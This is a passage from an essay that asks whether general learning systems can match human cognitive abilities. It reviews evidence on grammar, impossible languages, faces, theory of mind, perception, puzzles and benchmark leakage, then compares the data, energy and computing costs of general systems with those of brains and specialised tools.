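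If following a machine's thought means checking every step, a person can do it in principle but couldn't finish the steps for a single word in a lifetime. The checking also wouldn't bring much understanding, since after 400 working lives of arithmetic the clerks might learn that the next word is "the" without knowing why.

Deutsch could reply that understanding comes from explanations, which are usually much shorter than calculations. To understand a chess program's move, a person may only need to know that the knight now attacks the king and a rook at once, so the rook is lost. They don't go through millions of positions. If a machine's conclusions always have explanations like this, people can understand them without repeating the calculations.

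Nothing guarantees that people can grasp every explanation in full. The 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem relies on a computer to check well over a thousand separate cases. Mathematicians understand why the method works and can run the check again, but nobody keeps all the cases in mind. A machine's decision might depend on a million small considerations, with no pattern that would let anyone summarise them. People could still test whether the machine's decisions turned out well, but they couldn't grasp the whole reason for any one of them.

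Deutsch's remedy would be to give people the machine's speed and memory. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain so easily. Until someone can, the extra hardware has to remain outside the brain, and however fast it runs, people can take in its results only as fast as they can read.

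## Have general learners matched abilities thought to need modules?

Step 4 of the universality argument is that a general learner can match any cognitive module. Researchers can test this one ability at a time by training a network that has no special machinery for the ability and comparing its performance with people's. The networks usually need much more data than people do, so these tests compare only their output with people's.

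### Grammar

The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1960s that children are born with machinery specialised for grammar. One of his best-known examples is how English speakers form questions. "The man is happy" becomes "Is the man happy?", so a child might guess that the rule is to move the first "is" to the front. But for "The man who is tall is happy", that rule gives "Is the man who tall is happy?" The correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause, so it depends on how the phrases fit together rather than on word order. Chomsky thought children rarely hear sentences that reveal this, yet they don't make the mistake. He concluded that they never consider rules based on word order.

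Early networks seemed to need the same help. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, describe a 2018 study in which networks trained to turn statements into questions learned the wrong rule. In a 2025 study, networks given the same examples but a more realistic training objective learned the right one. Researchers have also examined and altered the internal workings of language models, and the results indicate that the models use information about how phrases nest inside one another.

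In ordinary conversation, language models now handle English grammar about as well as people do. In a March 2025 Turing test run by researchers at the University of California San Diego, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they judged the real humans to be. The test covers more than grammar, but a program with poor grammar would be very unlikely to pass it.

Sceptics have turned to testing models on stranger sentences. One team told models that "glart" was a name for a group of aliens and also meant "to please", then asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" was grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, weren't sure of the answer themselves. When they tried it on Claude Opus 4.6, the model gave the intended answer and added a sensible caveat about which aliens were doing the pleasing. They accept that models sometimes analyse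 sentences wrongly and don't always generalise as people do. But many people would fail the glart test too, so failing it is a poor reason to deny that models have learned grammar.

### Impossible languages

Chomsky has also objected that language models learn too much. In 2023 he and two co-authors wrote that the models can't distinguish languages people can learn from "impossible" ones nobody can. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) makes the same objection and adds that children can't learn grammatical patterns based on linear word order. If the models learn such patterns as easily as English, their success may be weak evidence of how children learn language.

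In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this by altering English texts to create artificial languages. They trained separate copies of the smallest GPT-2 model from scratch on each language and measured perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The models trained on the languages closest to normal English had the lowest perplexity, although some differences were very small.

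One of the languages Kallini and colleagues tested put each verb's ending four words after the verb, so learning the rule required counting. GPT-2 learned this rule, but less well than the normal one. The researchers traced how information moved through GPT-2 and found that the network had developed the same kind of solution for both rules.

*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with larger models. The table shows the increase in perplexity over a matching version of normal English. In its example sentence, each word counts as one token and S stands for the verb's ending.

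| Change to the language | "He cleans his very messy desk" might become | GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse everything after a random point | He cleans his desk messy very | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Put the verb ending four words late | He clean his very messy desk S | 33% | 13% | 1% |
| Put every other word first | He his messy cleans very desk | 30% | 15% | 10% |
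| Use one fixed shuffle for each sentence length | messy He desk his cleans very | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Shuffle each sentence at random | very desk He messy his cleans | 84% | 92% | 39% |

For the larger models, most of the gaps are much smaller. But these models had already learned ordinary English before Jia and colleagues trained them further. A model that knows English can treat reversed English as a simple code, so the results don't show that a large model would learn these languages equally easily from scratch.

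The random shuffles also can't reveal a human-like preference, because they would be hard for any learner. A sentence of six different words has 720 possible orders, so choosing one at random can add as much as 9.5 bits of unpredictable information. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) makes this criticism of Kallini and colleagues, and notes that GPT-2 learned several of the other languages almost as easily as English.

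Attempts to repeat the experiment in other languages have had mixed results. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 on translations of the same sentences in 12 languages. In every language except Italian, the real version was easier for GPT-2 than all of its scrambled versions. In Italian, swapping neighbouring tokens made no significant difference. But no level of difficulty separated all the real languages from all the impossible ones, since ordinary Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder for GPT-2 than English with its tokens scrambled in groups of three.

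Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, compared nine languages with six altered versions of each. The real language was easier to learn in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. They split text into tokens differently and changed some training settings, which may explain why their results differ. In a smaller experiment that trained each model only once, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) found that reversed English was much harder to learn than normal English, with a final prediction loss of 1.81 compared with 0.83. Kallini and Jia had both found that reversal made very little difference. A small network's preference for real languages therefore seems weak and dependent on the details of training.

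This is a problem for using language models as a theory of how children learn, but not for the universality argument. A learner that can master both English and languages no child could learn is more general than a child. Chomsky could still be right that children have an innate bias towards certain grammars, since the models show only that a learner with enough text can become fluent without that bias.

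### Faces

Psychologists have long treated face recognition as a classic example of a specialised ability, partly because people recognise upright faces much better than upside-down ones. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* describes a continuing debate over whether the monkey brain uses special machinery for faces or the same machinery it uses for other objects.

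To examine how such machinery could arise, Dobs, Martinez-Trujillo and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained some networks to recognise objects, some to recognise faces, and some to do both. Networks trained on one task did badly on the other. The networks trained on both developed separate systems for faces and objects, although nothing in their design required it. According to MIT News, the early steps of processing stayed general and the final ones became specific to faces.

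The researchers, however, chose face recognition as a task and supplied labelled photographs of faces. A baby doesn't get those labels, though an innate tendency to look at faces might partly serve the same purpose. The experiment shows that a general learner can build its own face module if it has to recognise faces and gets enough examples.

Kanwisher, Gupta and Dobs (2023), in *CNNs reveal the computational implausibility of the expertise hypothesis*, found that networks trained on general object categories were a better starting point than networks trained on faces for becoming expert in a category such as cars or birds. This makes it less likely that the brain uses its "face" machinery for whatever a person is expert in, such as telling cars apart.

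Networks trained specifically on faces have matched ordinary people at comparing photographs since the 2010s. Models that take in both text and images are less reliable. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) found that open models of this type lagged behind specialised systems. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an error rate of 10% on one set of photographs and 35% on a harder set. Both figures were measured at the setting where the model accepts strangers at the same rate as it rejects true matches, so guessing would give 50%. These were small models, so the results don't show how well the best current ones could do.

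### Other people's beliefs

In the 1990s the psychologist Alan Leslie argued that children have an innate mechanism for "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people believe and want. The standard test is a story about a false belief. Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out, and somebody moves it to a green one. A child who understands that Maxi still believes the chocolate is in the blue cupboard will say he'll look for it there.

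Language models did surprisingly well on such stories. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that the psychologist Michal Kosinski found GPT-3.5 was 93% accurate, about the level of a nine-year-old. Kosinski later used a stricter test, in which a model also had to answer questions about matching stories where nobody was mistaken. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories, so that the models couldn't have memorised them. On this test GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

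The psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to familiar stories about false beliefs could make GPT-3.5 answer incorrectly. In one such story, a person finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and so believes that it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 often still predicted that they would believe the label. It had apparently learned how such stories usually go without keeping track of what the person could see.

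GPT-3.5 is old by current standards, but newer models still have the problem. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, reports that the leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but that simple changes to the format still cause errors. Models also don't always act on what they say about someone's beliefs. For example, a model might correctly answer that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard but then, when playing his helper, fail to tell him that the chocolate has moved.

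Some evidence suggests that the models do more than match familiar stories. In 2024 researchers gave false-belief stories to two small models and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The classifiers could separately identify what the character believed and what was true. This shows that the models had the information they needed, though not that they always used it. Models have matched people on the standard tests but can't yet apply the ability as reliably.

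### Choices in psychology experiments

Cognitive scientists usually write a separate model for each kind of task, such as gambling, learning categories or planning. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to replace these with one general model, Centaur. They collected data from 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, and described each experiment in ordinary words. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 to predict each choice, keeping its original parameters fixed and adding new ones equal to 0.15% of their number. Training took five days on one graphics processor.

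Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people and experiments it hadn't seen. Their scores translate into the probability that each model typically gave to the choice a person actually made:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in the same experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A gambling task with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
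| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

The results in the first three rows are impressive, especially since the specialised models had the advantage of a scientist who knew the task. The logic result is weaker than it looks, because Centaur improved on Llama but may not have beaten guessing. The questions came from a law school entrance test that normally has five options, and if the experiment kept all five, an even guess would give each option a probability of 20%.

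Predicting a person's next choice from all their earlier ones is also easier than behaving like a person from the start. Binz and colleagues let Centaur play one of the gambling tasks by itself, and it earned an average of 54 points, compared with 53 for people. It also explored uncertain options about as much as people did. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that when Centaur acts by itself, it doesn't reproduce some of the typical patterns these experiments were designed to reveal. It also did badly on a card-sorting task that wasn't in its training data. Players have to discover a rule, such as sorting by colour, and notice when it changes without warning. Centaur kept following the old rule much more often than people do.

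Other critics object that Centaur doesn't explain anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could probably learn any data with some regularity, including data unrelated to people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether it models cognition or has only learned the quirks of its dataset. The lack of a mechanism matters for psychology, but step 4 requires only that the outputs match. The card-sorting result is the more important criticism here, because it suggests that Centaur doesn't match people on every new task.

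### Seeing and moving

Perception was Fodor's clearest case of modules, and general models are still weak at it. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues at Google (November 2026), presents 544 questions that are easy for people. One example, from Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question. Occasional slips would produce about the same drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets five answers in a row right 86% of the time. But 73% of the errors were in visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with errors on text. Kelly and colleagues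 started from questions that some model had already got wrong, so models would probably score higher on a random sample of everyday questions.

Other tests have found similar weaknesses. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 questions about images, on skills such as counting, reading text and following moving objects, and found consistent weaknesses on tasks that people do easily. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted models' mistakes into types and checked which became rarer when a model could work in several steps:

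| Type of mistake | Answering directly | Working in several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentifying an object, person or role | 181 | 147 |
| Misjudging size, distance or fit | 137 | 105 |
| Misreading which way something faces | 117 | 93 |
| Taking things that overlap in a picture to be aligned in space | 102 | 101 |

The first three types became about a fifth less common, but the last hardly changed. A model that has misunderstood a scene's layout can't correct this by thinking longer about its own mistaken description.

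Moving a body should be harder still for a system that learned mostly from text. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid robot and set them ten tasks. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is remarkable for a model that wasn't designed to control a body, but a healthy adult would fail far less often at everyday movements. The simulation also leaves out many of the difficulties of real floors and objects.

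### Unfamiliar puzzles

A sceptic might say that models only do well on tasks like those in their training data. Chollet created the ARC tests to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. In the third version, ARC-AGI-3, the player enters a small game-like world without instructions and has to experiment to find out how it works and what the goal is.

When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its worlds and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month, gives a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

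GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100%, a gain of almost 30 points, when the software around it was replaced with software adapted to OpenAI's models. This fits the proof by Cui and colleagues that the surrounding software can matter more than the model. Developers may also have trained their newer models on similar puzzles. Even so, a rise in scores from almost zero to more than 70% in eight months is strong evidence against the idea that general learners can't handle unfamiliar problems.

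### Did the answers leak?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that high scores are poor evidence of ability because models may have seen the answers in training. Language models learn from enormous amounts of web text, and many tests are on the web. In one experiment, researchers hid a wrong option from a multiple-choice question and asked commercial models to fill it in. Some could, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the question before. A review of 55 studies concluded that no method of detecting whether a model has already seen test material is reliable in every situation.

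Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after finding that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59% of them. Leading models scored about 23% on a newer test with private code, compared with more than 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified.

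The leaked solutions are good evidence that the old scores were too high, but the other findings are less clear. Some of the flawed problems rejected correct solutions, which would have made the scores too low. The newer test also has longer and harder tasks, so leaks can't explain the whole difference in scores, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge.

Using unsolved problems is a better way to rule out leaks. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast methods for computing the determinant of a large table, but the proofs show that no method using only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can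 compute the permanent. Scott Aaronson reported the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), and both have versions that a computer can check line by line.

No model could have memorised a proof that didn't exist, though it might have benefited from unpublished ideas. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method for its September proof about the equations of fluid flow after hearing of his unpublished work (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). OpenAI denies having seen that work. But leaks can hardly explain the number of results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, December 2026), djbinder found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025.

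These proofs also weaken Penrose's claim that no program can understand mathematics, because in practice they leave little evidence of a mathematical ability that only people have. They don't strictly refute the claim, since a proof that a computer can check stays within a formal system.

Mathematics is unusual, however, because a computer can check each answer, so a learner can practise without a human teacher. Landgrebe and Smith could also reply that their argument is about open-ended situations, such as conversations, where no fixed set of rules applies. The proofs show that leaks can't explain the models' mathematical ability, but not that a high score on a vision or software test is genuine.

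### Which abilities have general learners matched?

The evidence up to late 2026 supports different verdicts for different abilities:

| Ability | Have general learners matched people's output? |
|---|---|
| Using grammar in ordinary English | yes |
| Recognising faces | yes, with training on faces |
| Proving mathematical theorems | yes, and they have surpassed people on some famous problems |
| Solving unfamiliar puzzles | nearly, with the right surrounding software |
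| Understanding other people's beliefs | on standard tests, but less reliably when the wording changes |
| Choosing as people do in experiments | on many tasks, but not all new ones |
| Everyday seeing | on most single questions, but not consistently |
| Controlling a body | only in part |

Grammar and faces were two of the best-known candidates for innate modules, and general learners have matched both. So the claim that people need a special mechanism for an ability has been a poor guide to whether a machine can learn it. How many examples exist and how easily answers can be checked seem to matter more. People have written vast amounts of grammatical text and labelled millions of photographs of faces, but there are far fewer records of how it feels to balance on one leg. Proofs are easy to check because a computer can do it.

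## What does generality cost in data, energy and computing?

General learners that have matched people's output may not have done so with comparable resources. Current models use far more data than people do. Whether they also use more energy depends on what one counts.

### Words heard and tokens read

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month. *Growing Up in a Digital World* reported an average of 17,267 adult words a day in recordings from the homes of 84 two-year-olds, or about 520,000 a month, which is within Frank's range. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model from 2026, was trained on 33 trillion tokens.

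| How much speech the child hears | Words by age ten | Tokens the model read for each of those words |
|---|---|---|
| Frank's lower bound | 12 million | 2.8 million |
| The average from the recordings, continued for ten years | 63 million | 520,000 |
| Frank's upper bound | 120 million | 275,000 |

The ratios are a little too high because many tokens are only parts of words. Other models are trained on less text. *Motif 3* (2026), for example, describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, which is still about 200,000 tokens for each word in the middle row.

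The model also learned far more than a ten-year-old knows, including dozens of languages and a great deal of law and medicine. And children learn from more than words. If each of the two million fibres in a child's optic nerves carries just one bit per waking second, the child's eyes deliver about 46 terabytes in ten years, compared with about 130 terabytes for the model's text at four bytes a token. But most of this visual data is repetitive, and children born blind also learn to speak fluently, so sight can't explain the whole gap.

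Frank suggests two other explanations, that evolution gave children a head start and that they learn through conversation with people who adapt to them. He adds a third in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026), which analysed parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say at different ages. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to a power κ. If every word a child heard counted equally, κ would be 1, and doubling the child's age would double the odds. The lowest estimate of κ from his five datasets was 10.6, so doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. If 1% of children say a word at 15 months, 94% would say it at 30 months.

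Small GPT-2 models trained on 24 million words of speech to children had a κ of about 1. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo. Some of this acceleration in children's word learning must come from their getting better at speaking, since parents reported only the words their children said. Still, the acceleration suggests that children learn how to learn words, and that these models didn't.

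### The BabyLM Challenge

Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM Challenge have trained language models on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), children hear fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Researchers may train a model on the same text more than once, but since 2025 the organisers have capped the total, counting repeats, at ten times the word limit.

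One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "The keys are lost" and "The keys is lost". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on this test as a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. They did worse than both Llama and people on tests of understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

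They also couldn't reliably learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, as large models can. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits for this develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. So the number of words a child hears may be enough for a model to learn most of English grammar, but it needs far more to learn new tasks from a few examples.

Progress has been uneven. In 2025 no new entry in the 100-million-word track beat the winning design from 2024. The best version of that design averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, and the best new entry averaged 58.4. The 2026 competition added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. In early May the best English BLiMP score in that track was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). In October the leading model, described in *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026), scored 11 points above the baseline across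 the track's tests. But Edman and Fraser trained it on text that a large language model had summarised and translated. The large model's own training doesn't count towards the word limit, so this result is weak evidence of what a learner can do with a child's data alone.

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, doubt that we can learn much about children from the competition. Only about 10% of the 2024 winner's training text was speech to children, and the model saw each sentence ten times, whereas a child hears it once. They also found that models trained on realistic amounts of child-like data generally do worse than people on tests of syntax. These are good reasons not to treat the models as stand-ins for children, but for the universality argument it matters more that a learner with no special machinery for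 grammar learned so much of it from 100 million words.

### Energy

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in 20 years. The largest training run known to the research group Epoch AI was for xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the data centre did 4 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, a plausible figure for chips of that generation, the run used about 350 million kilowatt-hours. That is about as much as 100,000 brains use in 20 years. Newer models may well have used more, because the computing used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

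But unlike a brain, a trained model can be copied any number of times, so the energy used to train it can be divided among all its users. If 100 million people use the model, each person's share is 3.5 kilowatt-hours, about what a brain uses in a week.

Running the model is a separate cost. DeepSeek states that V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, which means about 10¹¹ operations. Chips are usually less efficient at producing text than at training. If they are ten times less efficient, a token takes 2.5 joules, and a text of 750 words, or about 1,000 tokens, costs roughly this much:

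| Writer | Energy |
|---|---|
| A person's brain, at 20 words a minute | 45,000 joules |
| The model, writing the text straight away | 2,500 joules |
| The model, after reasoning for 49,000 tokens | 125,000 joules |

These estimates are rough and incomplete. The brain's figures exclude the rest of the body, which the brain needs and which uses several times as much energy. The model's figures exclude the failed experiments before the final training run and the manufacture of the chips. Nobody knows how much of the energy used over the course of evolution to attribute to the brain. Even so, given the table, it is hard to claim that running a general model must take much more energy than human thought, though training one certainly takes a lot.

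### Three ways to play chess

Chess has the advantage that ratings measure strength fairly precisely. On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points in eleven games.

Stockfish is a program that plays only chess, by searching through possible continuations. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind's researchers described in 2017 and 2018, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. The same method also worked for Go and the Japanese game shogi. In a match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero beat the Stockfish of the time by 155 wins to 6, with the rest drawn, a lead of about 50 Elo points. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish, but it had first played 44 million training games on more than 5,000 specialised chips.

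General language models are much weaker at chess. *LLM CHESS* (2025) compared several with players on chess.com, where the average rating is 611 and Magnus Carlsen's is 2,839. Only OpenAI's o3 was better than the average player.

| System | Strength | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | at least 3,200 at full strength, according to *Mixture of Masters* (2026) | an ordinary computer |
| AlphaZero | about 50 points above the Stockfish of its time | nine hours of training on over 5,000 chips, then four chips during play |
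| o3, on a low reasoning setting | above 611, but far below 2,839 | about 10¹⁴ operations a move, if it writes 1,000 tokens and is as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro |

The ratings come from different groups of players, so only the large gaps mean much. A laptop that does 10¹¹ operations a second would need about 17 minutes to compute one move with the language model, while Stockfish would find a far better move in a second.

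Newer models seem to be stronger at chess, though the set-up affects the results. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played about evenly over 20 games against Stockfish limited to a rating of 2,200, but it chose from a list of moves that the engine supplied. Training on chess helps a great deal. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that a Llama model trained on chess reached a rating of about 2,630, which is grandmaster level.

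AlphaZero and the chess-trained Llama suggest that generality takes resources at two stages, training and use. A general learning procedure can produce an excellent specialist, and most of the resources it needs go into training. A system that has to be ready for any request also uses extra energy and computing on every move, because it runs billions of parameters that encode knowledge of French and tax law as well as chess.

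### How much to build in

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps at first, but that general methods that use growing computing power are far more effective in the long run. His examples are search and learning, which overtook hand-crafted knowledge in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision.

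The psychologist Gary Marcus had made the opposite case in a 2018 paper on AlphaZero. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of each game, a method for searching through moves, and a network laid out to suit a board. Marcus counted all of this as innate and argued that AI needs more such structure. On this view, AlphaZero's success doesn't show that a system without innate structure would work.

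Stockfish's later history supports Sutton's view. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network to judge positions, and by 2024 they had removed the hand-written rules for judging them. But they kept the search, which is also built in. Sutton counts search as a general method and Marcus counts it as innate structure, so part of their disagreement is about how to classify search.

Recent language models combine general learning methods with human decisions about training. DeepSeek's engineers used general learning methods to train separate specialist models for different domains, then trained a single model to reproduce their abilities. The Motif team started with 19 datasets, expanded to 57, and kept adjusting the mixture throughout training. People made many decisions about what these systems should learn and when, though nobody wrote rules of grammar or chess into them. Sutton told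 Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models aren't a clear case of his lesson, because they depend so heavily on human knowledge.

BabyLM tests what happens when data can't grow along with computing. In the two main tracks of the 2025 competition, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between the computing a team used and its model's score. The most successful entries changed the network's design or its training objective. Giving the model easy sentences first, a popular idea from child development, was less effective. So Sutton's advice works best where data are plentiful or a system can make its own, as AlphaZero did. The learner's inductive bias matters more when data are scarce, as Marcus would expect, but researchers often guess wrong about which bias will help.

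### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet's definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", which Goldfeder and colleagues quote, builds these costs in by taking account of three things:

- Priors (P): what the system knew before it met the task.
- Experience (E): what it has seen of the task since.
- Generalisation difficulty (D): how far the test goes beyond that experience.

If we leave out the weights for different tasks and skill levels, François Chollet's "On the Measure of Intelligence" defines a system's intelligence as its average value of D/(P + E) across tasks. D is how much generalization a task demands, P is the relevant knowledge built into the system, and E is the relevant information it gains from experience. A lookup table that stored replies for every possible conversation would have an enormous P but a D of zero, so it would score zero.

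Someone who plays ten games of chess a day for 20 years plays 73,000 games. AlphaZero played 600 times as many. It became a much better player than any person, but it learned less from each game. A language model's trillions of tokens could count as either priors or experience, but the formula adds the two, so the choice makes little difference and the score is low either way. People's innate priors are much smaller because they have to fit in the genome.

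Chollet's definition distinguishes between systems that are equally good at today's tasks, and the more efficient one will probably cope better with a task nobody has prepared it for. But efficiency is a poor guide to what a system can do for its users. Someone who needs a translation doesn't care how many books the translator read. The universality argument is about what a learner can eventually do, so low efficiency doesn't refute it, only the further inference that machines will learn as efficiently as people. Hassabis, who defends the argument, accepts this point. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain*, he says that the brain is far more sample-efficient and "doesn't need the entire internet to learn".

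### Paying for generality once

A general system can use specialized tools or build its own. A language model that plays chess badly can call Stockfish, and if Stockfish didn't exist, it could write an engine or train a network like AlphaZero. People do the same when they build calculators. The system then needs extra data, energy and computing for its generality only while it makes the tool. After that, each use takes only as much as a specialist would need.

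Suppose a model needs 10¹⁴ operations to do a task directly. It could instead use 10 million tokens, which take 10¹⁸ operations, to write and test a program that does the task in 10¹⁰ operations.

| Times the task comes up | Total operations, doing it directly | Total operations, building a tool first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ |
| 1 million | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ |
| 100 million | 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁸ |

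After about 10,000 uses, the tool has saved as much as it took to build, and copies of the model can share it. Training a tool can also take little computing, as with Centaur, which needed only one graphics processor. This is a strong answer to Goldfeder and colleagues' argument about finite energy, because a system that builds tools uses energy only on the tasks that come up.

A general model that builds a specialised tool saves resources overall only if the task recurs often enough to make up for building it. Someone must also be able to check that the tool works, which is easy for a chess engine and hard for a program that comforts grieving people. Building a tool doesn't supply missing data either. If a model has too few examples to learn a rare dialect, a specialised network trained on the same examples will probably have trouble too.

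The model must also be able to hand the job over in a short message. A chess position fits in one line of text and the answer is a single move, but picking up a wet glass requires quick corrections. A model that writes 100 tokens a second takes a fifth of a second to write a 20-token command, during which a dropped glass falls 20 centimetres. People take about as long to react to what they see and leave faster corrections to reflexes, so a robot can sensibly leave its grip to a fast controller.

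This arrangement fails when the right movement depends on both rapid sensing and general knowledge. Suppose a child reaches for the glass just as it begins to slip. Only the controller detects the slip, but only the general model has the information that the glass contains hot tea and that children pull away when startled. If the controller sends all its sensor data to the model, the response arrives too late. Engineers could instead put the model's knowledge into the controller, but the controller would then be a general system that has to run hundreds of times a second.

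### Learning during use

Tools also help less when a system has to keep learning while it works. Developers normally stop updating a language model's weights before people use it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that training a network on something new can overwrite what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The brain seems to avoid this by storing new memories quickly and fairly separately in the hippocampus, while the cortex changes more gradually.

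Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. In June 2025 Patel called it a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve within a few years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed. In August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfactory solution in 2026. In March 2026 Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik still described AI systems as unable to learn once in use, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*. They proposed a system with one part that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a third that controls when each is used.

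A model can already get around part of the problem by writing notes and reading them later. This works well for facts, such as a customer's address or the reason a test failed last week, but less well for skills. A violinist couldn't put a year of practice into notes for someone who had never played, and a robot that learns the feel of a particular old gearbox may have the same difficulty.

The alternative is to keep changing the weights. Training on a token takes about three times as much computing as just reading it, and engineers often have to mix in old training data to prevent forgetting. A training run uses little energy and computing per person when 100 million people share the result, but what a model learns in one person's workshop may be useless to everyone else. Each copy then has to do its own learning, as each human brain does, so the difference in efficiency between models and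 brains matters again.

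## What does the argument imply about AI timelines?

If human abilities are computable, universality implies that a machine with enough memory could run the program for a human mind, which removes one reason for thinking that AI will never match people. But the argument is no reason to expect this by 2030 rather than 2130, because it was just as sound in 1951, when the Manchester computer was as universal as a modern data centre apart from its smaller memory. Cannell makes a similar point about learning in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, writing that a small universal learner is in theory just as general as one the size of a planet.

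A forecast needs two further numbers: the cost of learning the hardest human ability, and the rate at which affordable computing grows.

### Cost and growth

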